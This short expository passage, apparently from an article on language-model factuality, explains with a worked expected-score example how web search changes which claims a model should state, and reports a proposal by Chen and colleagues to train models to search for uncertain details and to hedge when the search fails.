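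Search also changes which claims are worth stating. Suppose the model finds the chemist's obituary and its confidence in her birth date rises from 0.05 to 0.95. If the scoring subtracts 0.6 for each claim stated, including the date now adds 0.35 to the expected score. But if the model finds a namesake's obituary, it may become just as confident in a wrong date. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to search for the details they are unsure of. For the chemist, this would mean looking up her adviser and birth date, and writing that she was born in the 1920s if the search doesn't find the date.
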